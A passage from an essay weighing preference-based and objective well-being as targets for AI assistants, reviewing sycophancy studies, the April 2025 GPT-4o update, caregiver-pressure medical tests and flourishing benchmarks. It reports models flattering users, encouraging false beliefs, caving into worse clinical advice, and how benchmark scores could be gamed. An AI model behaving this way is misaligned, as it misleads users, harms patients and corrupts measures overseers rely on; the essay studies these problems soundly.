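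To find out how common the result is, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of what someone had done or planned to do. The models endorsed the person's actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where voters had sided against the writer, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

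The technology news site The Decoder reported an example in which a writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. The reply from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, called the writer's intention to clean up commendable and expressed regret about the lack of bins.

Endorsing an action is sycophantic only if the action doesn't deserve it. The researchers chose posts that voters had condemned, so a model could differ from the voters only by being kinder. Their third dataset avoids this problem because it consists of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among replies that explicitly took a side, the models endorsed 47% of these acts. The median model took a side on only 1,432 of the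 statements, so outright endorsement was probably closer to one in ten overall, which is still a lot for acts like forgery.

Cheng and her co-authors also ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, to test how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit voters had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to be about as sycophantic as leading commercial models and another to be much less so.

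People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot about their own conflict rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other, compared with 10% in the live conversations. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like made no significant difference, nor did whether participants believed a human had written it.

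Participants nevertheless thought more highly of the sycophantic replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) cover two of the three experiments in a preprint with the same title. In both, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher on average, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The preprint suggests that people's intentions may have changed because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often. Someone who rates a reply on its own can easily miss a consideration that it leaves out.

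The experiments compared two chatbots but had no control group without a conversation, so some of the difference may come from the franker chatbot talking people into apologising. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the conversation, and nobody checked who apologised. Willingness to make amends is also not the same as well-being, since some quarrels end friendships that were doing a person no good. The results do support the claim that people rate a reply as better advice partly because it takes their side, even in disputes where most outsiders think they are wrong.

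### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas and agreeing with almost anything. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published the following week, OpenAI explained that it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measurements looked good.

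Because OpenAI changed several things at once and investigated itself, the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does show that measures of approval can all agree and still be misleading. Users also objected once they saw the pattern, although individual replies had presumably pleased many of them.

However, not everyone wanted a less ingratiating model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 later that year, many users publicly asked for the old model back, some because of its tone and personality (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, *When AI Gives Advice*, 2026). They may not have been the same people who complained in April, in which case no single set of ratings could have satisfied both groups.

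### Approval in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models did the reading and classified each conversation. The researchers were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would do one of the following:

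- leave the user with false beliefs, as when an assistant confirms that her colleagues and the intelligence services are watching her
- replace her own value judgements, as when it declares her partner toxic and tells her to leave
- lead her to act against her values, as when it scripts every message she sends to someone she is dating

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

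To find out whether people liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three risks, conversations where it was moderate or severe received a higher proportion of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had apparently come to believe something false because of the assistant still gave more approval than average. Users who had acted or judged against their own values gave much less. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message the assistant had drafted and realising that it didn't sound like them. The thumbs ratings therefore reflected harm that users had noticed, but someone who has just acquired a false belief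 doesn't know that it is false.

Users who gave approval in these data may not have liked the risky part, since they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who press the button may also not be typical users. The classifications came from a model and were sometimes wrong, although in a check more than 95% were within one step of human judgements on a four-step severity scale.

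In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model choose the best reply from samples of increasing size. If the model had preferred disempowering replies, it would have chosen them more often as the samples grew. Their frequency changed little in either direction. This suggests that careful training on ratings removed most of the preference for disempowering replies seen in the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did little to discourage such replies.

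### Advice and how people feel afterwards

Ratings and intentions are collected too early to show whether advice helped anyone. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore contacted participants again two to three weeks after they had talked to GPT-4o. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK and randomly assigned most of them to a 20-minute conversation about their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests.

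At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice was more consequential or harder to reverse. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

The researchers combined about ten questionnaires on mood, anxiety, life satisfaction and similar matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had talked about hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a bad job or an illness. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true in the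 hobby group. Those who follow suggestions may be people whose lives were already improving.

The trial doesn't show that the advice was useless. One conversation with a sensible friend might not change a well-being score two weeks later either, and since every participant talked to a chatbot, the trial can't show whether doing so was better than nothing. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and they filtered out harmful replies, although very few needed it. But a company that measured benefit by how often users took its model's advice would have seen a clear success, even though the well-being scores showed no lasting advantage over a chat about gardening.

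Giving the model personal information about participants raised the proportion who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. At the follow-up, participants given personalised advice had slightly higher well-being than those given unpersonalised advice, but no higher than the control group.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships once a day for five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, a profile drawn from a questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. Personalisation affected how much participants disclosed and how they received the advice. But how competent and useful they found the model, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If so, a rating partly reflects how long someone has been using the system, independently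 of the quality of the reply. This doesn't settle whether the system also changes what people want.

### Asking raters about the long run

One remedy is to ask raters what will help instead of what they like. Kumar and colleagues tried something close to this with requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They recruited 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and fitness coaches, and showed them four unlabelled answers to each request. Two came from Reddit users, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. The raters ranked the answers twice, once by which was best overall and once by which would most benefit the person asking if they followed it for several months.

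The raters preferred both models' answers to the Reddit users', whether they ranked them overall or by long-term benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 came out about equal overall. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, although the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 49 raters ranked edited versions of the answers. Human advice that a model had polished came first overall, while GPT-4o's advice, polished in the same way, came first for long-term benefit.

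These shifts are small, and some may be due to chance. But they suggest that a rater's ranking depends partly on the question she is asked, so she has no single stated preference to collect. The developers choose the question, and their choice affects the rewards.

The new question did not obviously produce better answers, however. GPT-4o gained when the raters considered the long run, but they had also scored it as slightly more focused than GPT-5 on pleasing the person. They may have been right, since people are more likely to stick with advice from someone encouraging. But they were guessing how the next few months would go, and no one followed up with the people who had asked for help. Proposals to train on outcomes that people report later try to avoid this guesswork.

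### When someone else bears the consequences

In the cases so far, the person stating a preference has also been the person whose well-being is at stake. But parents, pet owners and the adult children of frail parents often ask on behalf of someone else, and an assistant that does what they want may harm a patient who took no part in the conversation.

Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested this with 450 cases drawn from clinical guidelines and reference works, divided equally between older adults, children and animals. Another language model played the carer. In some conversations the carer only asked what to do and followed up on the answer. In others the carer said they preferred a course of action that the guidelines showed to be worse for the patient. The medical facts were the same in both.

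Most of the models at first gave appropriate advice in about nine cases out of ten. The researchers then counted how often that advice became inappropriate within five turns. When the carer said they preferred the worse option, this happened 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points more often than in neutral conversations, depending on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, the cumulative rate was 7.1% at the first reply, 42.0% after one follow-up and 70.2% by the fifth turn, compared with about 19% when the carer expressed no preference. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was only spitting up milk, while still giving the medical reasons against the drug.

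Other kinds of pressure had less effect. When carers were frightened or insisted that they knew the patient best, but did not ask for the worse option, the rate rose by only 2.0 to 6.9 points on average. But GPT-5.6 Sol gave way in 33.9% of cases when the carer simply stated a preference for the worse option, and in 65.2% when she added that the recommended care would be hard to manage. Some of those concessions might be defensible in a real clinic, because a treatment that nobody can carry out would not help the patient. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting advice as inappropriate only if it left the patient at a meaningful clinical disadvantage.

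Simulated carers may be more persistent than real ones. A language model also judged the replies, with two medical trainees checking 60 of the conversations. The researchers did not try to show that training on ratings caused the behaviour, though one would expect it from models that had learned to please the user.

In 112 of the cases about older people, either the patient or the patient's adult child expressed the same preference. The models gave way to about the same extent in both situations, and when talking to the adult child they often did not ask what the patient wanted. This is hard to defend on any theory of well-being. A desire theorist believes that an old woman's wish to avoid physiotherapy bears directly on what is good for her, but that her son's wish for her to avoid it does not, unless she also cares about sparing him the trouble.

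### What a preference theorist can accept

An objective theory of well-being isn't needed to explain why people approve of replies that do them no good. Approval of a reply reflects only one of the things a person wants, and rarely the most important. The student wants to hear that her story is superb, but she cares more about seeing it in print. If the flattering reply leads her to submit it with a broken ending, she has satisfied the first wish at the expense of one that matters more to her. A preference theorist can say that this is bad for her without appealing to an objective good.

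Much of the evidence fits this description. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment partly by whether a user's judgements and actions match her own values, and they explicitly reject training assistants to hold a fixed set of good values. The people who regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and the users who complained about GPT-4o in April 2025, judged the results by their own standards and were disappointed. Russell could accept all of this, since his target is what people want for their whole future.

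The well-being scores in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues don't settle the question either. They mostly measure how people felt and how satisfied they were, which fits hedonism best. A desire theorist could object that someone who took the advice and finally changed careers got what she wanted, even if she felt no happier two weeks later. Aristotle would also have objected to the questionnaires, because he thought living well was something a person does over a complete life.

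To separate the two theories, we would need people who know exactly what each reply will lead to and still prefer one that an objective theorist thinks is worse for them. Sharma and colleagues raise such a possibility when they say that users' approval could reflect a robust desire to defer. A user might understand that she is handing most of her decisions to an assistant, have seen the results, and be glad to be rid of those decisions. An objective theorist who thinks that running one's own life is part of living well will say she is missing something, and a preference theorist will disagree. Further measurement of her approval or mood would not settle which of them is right.

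A preference theorist who sets momentary approval aside has to say which preferences count. Regret does not always identify them. Among the users who came to believe in conspiracies with Claude's encouragement, some ended relationships or confronted the supposed culprits, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. They approved of the conversation at the time and still approved of what it had led them to do. A preference theorist who thinks the conversation went badly for these users has to appeal to what they would want if they knew there was no conspiracy, rather than what they want now.

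## Objective well-being as an AI system's target

On an objective theory of well-being, the users who came to believe in conspiracies were worse off because they lost friends and their grasp of what was happening around them. These are losses whatever anyone wants, so an objective theorist can explain what went wrong without asking what the users would have wanted if they had known the truth. But an AI system can't aim at "what is good for people" until someone specifies what that includes and what to do when goods conflict.

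### What could fill the standard

Perfectionists derive the contents of well-being from human nature. They hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person develops the capacities that make her human, which is roughly what Aristotle's function argument was meant to show. Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is among the most detailed modern versions. Hurka names three kinds of capacity: physical capacities, theoretical reason (forming well-grounded beliefs) and practical reason (forming aims and achieving them). He proposes measuring the two kinds of reason by giving more weight to beliefs and aims that are general and that many others depend on, so understanding a law of physics is worth more than knowing how many blades of grass are in a field. Feeling pleasure is not one of these capacities, and a pure perfectionist has to deny that pain is bad in itself, which is hard to believe.

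Other objective theorists offer a list of goods, which can include pleasure, and don't try to derive it from anything. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives achievement, understanding, friendship and play as examples. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He refuses to weigh these goods against each other because he thinks that none is more basic than the rest and that they have no common unit. He thinks people may build their lives around some of them and neglect others, as long as they never act directly against any.

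Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum care more about a person's real opportunities, which Sen calls capabilities, than about what she does with them. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a society owes everyone a minimum of each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for too little of another. Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list. He leaves the choice of capabilities and their weights to public discussion, and accepts that the result may rank only some of the options.

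All these theories give an assistant some reason to coach the student who wants only a certificate. An assistant that aimed at her capabilities would try to ensure that she could write an essay, and could then leave her to choose whether to write one. But people lose the ability to write, or never acquire it, if they don't practise, so this assistant would also have a reason to interfere a little now.

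### Two models of the user

Sparks and Wright compare two models an assistant could use to understand a person. On the economic model, a rational person has stable, consistent preferences over the lives she might lead, and acts to satisfy them. On the Aristotelian model, rationality also requires good ends and fitting feelings. They describe four people to show how the choice of model would affect an assistant's behaviour.

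Ebenezer works tirelessly for money and neglects everything else, including his relationships, which is entirely consistent with his preferences. An economic assistant would check carefully that he wasn't deluded about those preferences, then help him get richer. An Aristotelian assistant would take his true objective to be wealth in the sense of the right amount of money, handled well and compatible with the rest of a good life.

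Sherlock keeps taking a drug although he judges that he should stop. He knows how it harms him, and he has no overwhelming craving. An economic assistant would have to work out whether he really prefers to quit or to carry on, and it might help him quit or help him come to terms with carrying on. An Aristotelian assistant would treat his judgement as his objective and his drug use as weakness of will, and would help him quit.

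Carnegie gives large sums to charity because he thinks he should, but he hates doing it. An economic assistant would probably find nothing to correct, since he is doing what he chose. An Aristotelian assistant might help him learn to enjoy giving.

Emma gives money to one person in need and nothing to the next, depending on how she feels that day. Both the economic assistant and the Aristotelian assistant would encourage her to reflect, the first to help her find out what she already prefers and the second to teach her what is worth wanting. The Aristotelian assistant would still have more to teach her if she began to behave consistently without knowing why.

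Economists can try to deal with Sherlock's case by adding second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Sherlock wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it, and an assistant could help him resist the craving. Sparks and Wright answer that the economic model gives no reason to favour the second-order preference. In that model, only the inconsistency is a fault, and an assistant could remove it just as well by persuading Sherlock to stop minding his habit. It could likewise end Carnegie's discomfort by talking him out of charity.

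This is a good answer to the bare economic model, but Russell can say more, because his machine serves preferences over complete futures. If Sherlock compares a whole life with the drug to one without it and ranks the sober life higher, each dose is a mistake by his own standards, like a chess player's losing move. Ebenezer is a harder case for a preference theorist, because he could make the same comparison and still choose the money.

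Sparks and Wright separate interpreting a person's objectives from helping him achieve them. They suggest that Ebenezer might have full authority over the interpretation without having full authority over the help, but they don't conclude that a machine should run his life. Russell also rejects machines that are completely loyal to their users, because a user may want help harming someone else.

A machine that is better than its users at identifying what is good for them may also be hard to control. Russell's case for letting people block a machine's plans depends on those people judging well, and Ebenezer is a poor judge of his own good. Sparks and Wright reply that a machine could not learn about the human good without people. Only someone who feels fear can be brave, for example, and they think human feelings are the main source of evidence about what courage or compassion requires. A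 machine would therefore have to keep learning even from people who often act foolishly. This is a stronger reason to consult people in general than to defer to Ebenezer about money, and Sparks and Wright accept that it does not fully answer the worry about paternalism.

### Russell and his Aristotelian critics

The Lyceum Project, which applies Aristotle's ethics to AI, criticises Russell more strongly. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) accuse him of assuming without argument that morality consists in satisfying human preferences as far as possible. They object that preferences may rest on false information or prejudice, or may result from oppression. They also object to adding preferences up, because if enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat a few Christians, the Romans' preferences could outweigh the Christians'.

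Tasioulas had already argued that well-being can't be an end state such as pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a government could produce that state by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. He thinks living well consists largely in succeeding at worthwhile activities, which nobody can do passively. A preference theorist might answer that the drug would frustrate most people's preferences, because they want to do things for themselves.

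The example of the lions is an objection to adding up benefits across people, so it doesn't favour well-being over preferences as a target. A machine that added up well-being would have the same problem if enough Romans got enough pleasure from the show. Ober and Tasioulas accept this, since they also reject the idea that people should always maximise overall well-being. Their point about misinformed and prejudiced preferences is more relevant to the choice of target, and preference theorists usually respond to it by correcting the preferences.

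Russell defends preferences mainly because he thinks nobody should decide for everyone else what is valuable. Nathan Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes a passage from Russell's 2019 book that responds to critics who ask whose values he plans to install. Russell answers that he is warning against installing any, because getting them exactly right is very difficult and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He wants machines to predict, for each individual, "which life that person would prefer", with billions of separate models if necessary.

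Gardels argued that humanity has no single conception of the good life. Russell replied that a machine could easily respect these differences. Even one that maximised the sum of everyone's utilities would act on American preferences when its choice affected only Americans, and on Chinese preferences when it affected only Chinese people. Where their preferences conflicted, it would have to make trade-offs, as any decision-maker would.

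This is a strong argument against writing a fixed list of goods into a machine, but a weaker one against well-being as the target, because a machine could be as uncertain about what is good for people as Russell's machine is about what they prefer. Russell himself writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that machines should respond to human values and needs, "whatever they are", and people can need things they don't want. The two targets differ in what designers have to supply at the start. A machine could watch Ebenezer indefinitely and never learn that he was missing anything unless it already had some idea of what a good life might include. Russell's machine also needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, but these are about how people think, and are less controversial than assumptions about how they should live.

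Some writers on alignment expect science to supply the missing assumptions. They work in the natural-law tradition, which descends from Thomas Aquinas, and hold that facts about human nature make health, social bonds, meaningful work and the ability to direct one's own life good for people. Biology, psychology and history can reveal these goods, and people can be wrong about them just as they can be wrong about physics. These writers want an AI system to understand what is good for people and be guided by that, rather than pursue a ranked list of goods.

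Research can show that lonely people tend to die younger, but to conclude from this that friendship is good, we must assume that a longer life is good. The research also doesn't show how to weigh friendship against knowledge. An AI system without a ranking of these goods would still need to advise a graduate choosing between a research post abroad and a job near her friends.

### How a system could learn a person's good

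To learn preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how people act on what they want. To learn what is good for them, it also needs a model of how often they want what is good for them. If G is what is good for a person, R is what she wants and b is her behaviour, and if G affects b only through R, then:

P(G | b) ∝ P(G) × Σ P(b | R) × P(R | G)

where the sum is over the different things she might want. The term P(R | G) is the new one. If people's wants have little to do with their good, watching them reveals little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learning to write would be good for half of all students. Of those it would help, 80% hand in essays that an assistant wrote, and of the others, 90% do. When a machine sees a student hand in such an essay, the probability that learning to write would be good for her falls only from 50% to 47%. Sparks and Wright accept that this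 inference is less secure than the one from behaviour to preferences, and that nobody has yet developed the formal tools for it.

A machine might do better by studying only people who live well. Sparks and Wright consider a version in which programmers choose the models of virtue and the machine helps everyone else act as those people would, without having to work out why their actions are good. But if the programmers picked too few people, or the wrong ones, the machine would have a bad target, which is the problem value learning was supposed to solve. Even a virtuous person's choices would not transfer easily to people in different situations, just as the amount of food that suits the wrestler Milo would be too much for a beginner.

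Experts can also judge a machine's behaviour instead of whole lives. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues drew 809 measures of chatbot behaviour from 26 benchmarks. For example, a chatbot does well if it helps a student reason her way to a solution. They tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations and had a language model judge the results. The tested models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours only 16.3% of the time.

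Human experts reviewed a sample, and a majority of them agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases, which supports the claim that the models behaved as described. Because the users were simulated, any evidence that this behaviour is good for people has to come from the earlier research behind each measure.

Another option is to ask people how their lives are going. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, developed a short questionnaire about five areas of life: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, and close relationships. A longer version adds financial and material stability, which he regards as a means of sustaining the rest. He chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them and people want them for their own sake.

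Both of his reasons refer to what people want. An objective theorist can treat this agreement as evidence that health, for example, is good, while a desire theorist will say health is good because people want it. Some of the questions are also about preferences. One asks whether a person's relationships are as satisfying as she wants them to be, so someone who has no friends and wants none could give herself the highest score.

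### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Gloo, a technology company that works mainly with churches and other religious organisations, tested AI models on VanderWeele's five areas, plus finances and faith. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, called the Flourishing AI Benchmark. VanderWeele considers religious community a route to flourishing, along with family, work and education, but not one of its main components. Gloo made faith a separate dimension, citing its importance to many people and research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

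The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and world religions. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations. Language models playing the role of experts judge the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is actionable. The models may also score the advice on other dimensions, so advice about a pension can earn marks for relationships if it suggests talking to one's family.

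Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven numbers together and takes the seventh root. A low score in one dimension therefore lowers the result more than it would lower an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 came first of 28 models with 72 out of 100, short of a target of 90 that the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. It scored 88 for finances and 87 for character but only 43 for faith. Without the faith dimension, its overall score would have been 78.

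Gloo later added a version that judges answers by Christian standards. In its *Flourishing AI Insights Report* of December 2025, xAI's Grok 4 scored 85 on the general version and 63 on the Christian one. All 36 models in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) scored lower on the Christian version. The rankings also differed. GPT-5.5 Pro was among the leaders on the general version, with 83 or 84, but scored 70 on the Christian one, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 82 and 78. The 2026 scores are not reliably comparable with those from 2025, because the average for faith had risen from 35 to 79 by December, which suggests that the test had changed along with the models.

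Gloo concludes that the models have secular assumptions and are not neutral about values. That may be so, but the benchmark isn't neutral either. Both versions of the benchmark use the same headings, yet a model can rank near the top on one and much lower on the other. People who agree that "meaning" belongs on the list may disagree about what a meaningful life involves.

### Delayed outcomes and gamed measures

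None of these tests tracks whether a user's life improves. To train a model on real outcomes, developers would need to know which replies had helped, but the effects may take months to appear. By then, the user will have had hundreds of other conversations, and perhaps a new job or a divorce, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one reply. Karina Vold, Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay have US$3.6 million for a three-year project on designing AI for long-term well-being instead of short-term satisfaction, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*.

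Objective well-being is a difficult target partly because small effects take large trials to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs about 16/d² people in each. For an effect of 0.1 on well-being, which is small but worth having, that is 1,600 people per group. A single reply might have an effect of 0.01, which would take 160,000 people per group to detect, whereas a thumbs up on that reply takes a second and costs almost nothing to collect.

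Developers could instead train on early signs of benefit, such as a user's mood a week later or an expert's opinion of the reply. But a measure usually becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose each reply's score is its real benefit plus an error, and the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a reply scores 4 points above average, its expected benefit is only 2 points above average, because part of a high score usually comes from error. A system trained on the score can do even worse if it learns to produce errors that raise the score.

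A model could do this in several ways on the Flourishing AI Benchmark. It could mention family, purpose and prayer whenever someone asked about a pension. It might also learn to always offer advice, because a reply that only defers to someone else gets the same minimum score as a harmful one.

Gloo's results suggest that wording can make a large difference. Between December and June, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B gained two points on the Christian version. Some answers about faith went from scoring 0 to scoring in the 70s and 80s, and Gloo noticed that the new answers were warmer and used more religious vocabulary. The judge for faith also rated more of the model's other answers relevant (39%, up from 24%), and Gloo could not explain why. There is no sign that anyone trained the model to do well on the test, but such training could easily have produced the same gains.

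### Knowledge against friendship

Even perfect measurements would not tell the graduate which job to take. Suppose that the research post abroad (option A) would give her 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 3 for friendship, while the job near her friends (option B) would give her 4 and 6. If knowledge has weight w and friendship has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are:

A: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

B: 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w

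Option A is better only if w is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. She should go abroad if the weights are equal, but stay if friendship matters one and a half times as much as knowledge.

The weight also depends on the units. If the researchers had scored friendship out of 20, her scores for it would be 6 and 12, and A would win only if w were above 0.6. So "knowledge counts for half" means nothing until someone has decided how much friendship is worth one point. The rule for combining the scores matters too:

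| Rule | Better option |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average, equal weights | A, by 5.5 to 5 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights, as in the Flourishing AI Benchmark | Neither: both score about 4.9 |
| A minimum of 4 for each good, in the spirit of Nussbaum | B, because A provides too little friendship |
| No common scale, as Finnis and Tasioulas hold | Neither, and she may reasonably choose either |

In a similar example from Tasioulas, teaching may suit someone better than surgery, but no single career need be best for her. There may just be a few careers, none worse than the others. An assistant that accepted this could still warn the graduate against a job that offered neither knowledge nor friends, but it would have nothing to maximise when comparing A and B.

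Someone has to set any weights that are used. Gloo's equal weights are also a decision, because they make faith count as much as health. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of models in their benchmark changed with the weights. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026) reports in *Reading the Label on AI* that anyone may help decide what that benchmark measures. More contributors would probably make the list less parochial, but they would still have to agree on the weights.

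Experts can help with the scores. For example, a psychologist might know how often people who move abroad keep their old friends. But she may not know better than anyone else how much those friendships are worth.

Sen would put the question to the public, but people in different countries may answer it differently. The Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele helps to run, surveys more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory. In Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy* (2026), he explains that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives and finances more highly, while people in middle-income countries report better relationships and more meaning. Indonesia and the Philippines are among the five highest overall, and Japan is one of the two lowest. A measure that gave most of the weight to finances would probably produce a different order. The scores are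 also self-reported, and people in Indonesia and Japan may use the rating scale differently.

The graduate could also set the weights herself, while the list of goods stayed objective. Ober and Tasioulas favour something like this, since they think there is often more than one acceptable way to order the goods, and that people form their characters partly by choosing between them. But if she may choose any weights, Ebenezer may give friendship no weight, and an assistant would have no more grounds to correct him than Russell's machine has.

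An objective theorist therefore has to limit the weights a person may give to different goods. Suppose that Ebenezer's present life scores 10 for material security and 0 for friendship, while a more sociable life would score 6 and 5. His present life comes out ahead if material security gets more than 5/9 (about 0.56) of the total weight. If the most he may give it is 0.5, he is making a mistake, but if the limit is 0.6, he might not be.

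## The charge that an objective standard is imposed

Many critics of objective theories think these theories judge a person's life by a standard that has no authority over her, and that building the standard into a widely used AI system would make this worse. Ebenezer, who neglects everyone around him to make money, might object to a limit on how much weight he may give to material security, because he didn't set the limit and would never agree to it.

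### The charge in premises

A standard is imposed on someone if its authority rests on nothing that she accepts or would accept. The charge can then take this form:

1. An objective standard of well-being applies to people whatever they want.
2. Some people don't accept the standard, or anything that supports it, and would not do so after thinking it over.
3. So the standard is imposed on those people.
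4. An AI system should not treat people according to a standard that is imposed on them.
5. So an AI system should not aim at objective well-being.

An objectivist could deny premise 2 if she thought everyone would accept the standard after enough reflection, but she could hardly be confident that everyone would. Most of the debate is about premise 4, which critics have defended on grounds of alienation, authority, pluralism and power.

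The alienation version of the charge is that a standard imposed on a person may not be a standard of her own good at all. In a much-quoted passage from 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton wrote that what is valuable for a person must have some connection with what he would find attractive if he were rational and aware. Denying this, he thought, would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, describes Ann, whose job is tedious and pointless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to tell Ann that all three are doing her good because work, family and religion are good for people.

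The authority version of the charge is about who decides. Sparks and Wright consider the view that Ebenezer has a right to think greed is good even if he is wrong, and that no machine should have the authority to question how he lives as long as he harms no one else. On this view, interference requires his actual consent, even if he would have consented had he been wiser.

The pluralism version comes from John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he explained that honest and sensible people continue to disagree about how to live because the evidence is complicated, they weigh it differently, and their judgement depends partly on their experiences. He called these difficulties the burdens of judgement, and thought that people who recognise them will not impose their own complete view of life on others. If this applies to AI, nobody should build one conception of the good life into a system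 that serves everyone, even if that conception is true. However, Rawls was writing about state power, and people can change their AI assistant more easily than their government.

The power version of the charge is that whoever writes the standard may make mistakes or write it to suit themselves. For example, a company that sells an AI companion benefits if the standard counts talking to it as friendship. Mistakes also matter more when many people use the same system. Suppose any adviser has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether a hermit needs company. If the hermit asks three independent advisers and follows the majority, the chance of bad advice falls to 2.8%. If she asks three assistants built on the same standard, it stays at 10%, because all three will make the same mistake.

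### The preference theorist's answer

Preference theorists hold that whatever a person wants for its own sake is good for that person, and that there is no further standard. Each person therefore sets the standard for how well his own life goes, and a system that helps him get what he wants imposes no outside standard on him. The economist John Harsanyi called this the principle of preference autonomy. In deciding what is good for an individual, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

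The words "for its own sake" exclude things that people want only as a means. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good.

Heathwood finds it hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that don't interest her and never will. On his view, objective lists look convincing because almost everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which makes them seem good for everybody. If we imagine an unusual person who has no interest in either, he finds it at least as plausible that they do her no good as that they benefit her. An objectivist will disagree about this person, and ordinary people's lives can't settle the dispute.

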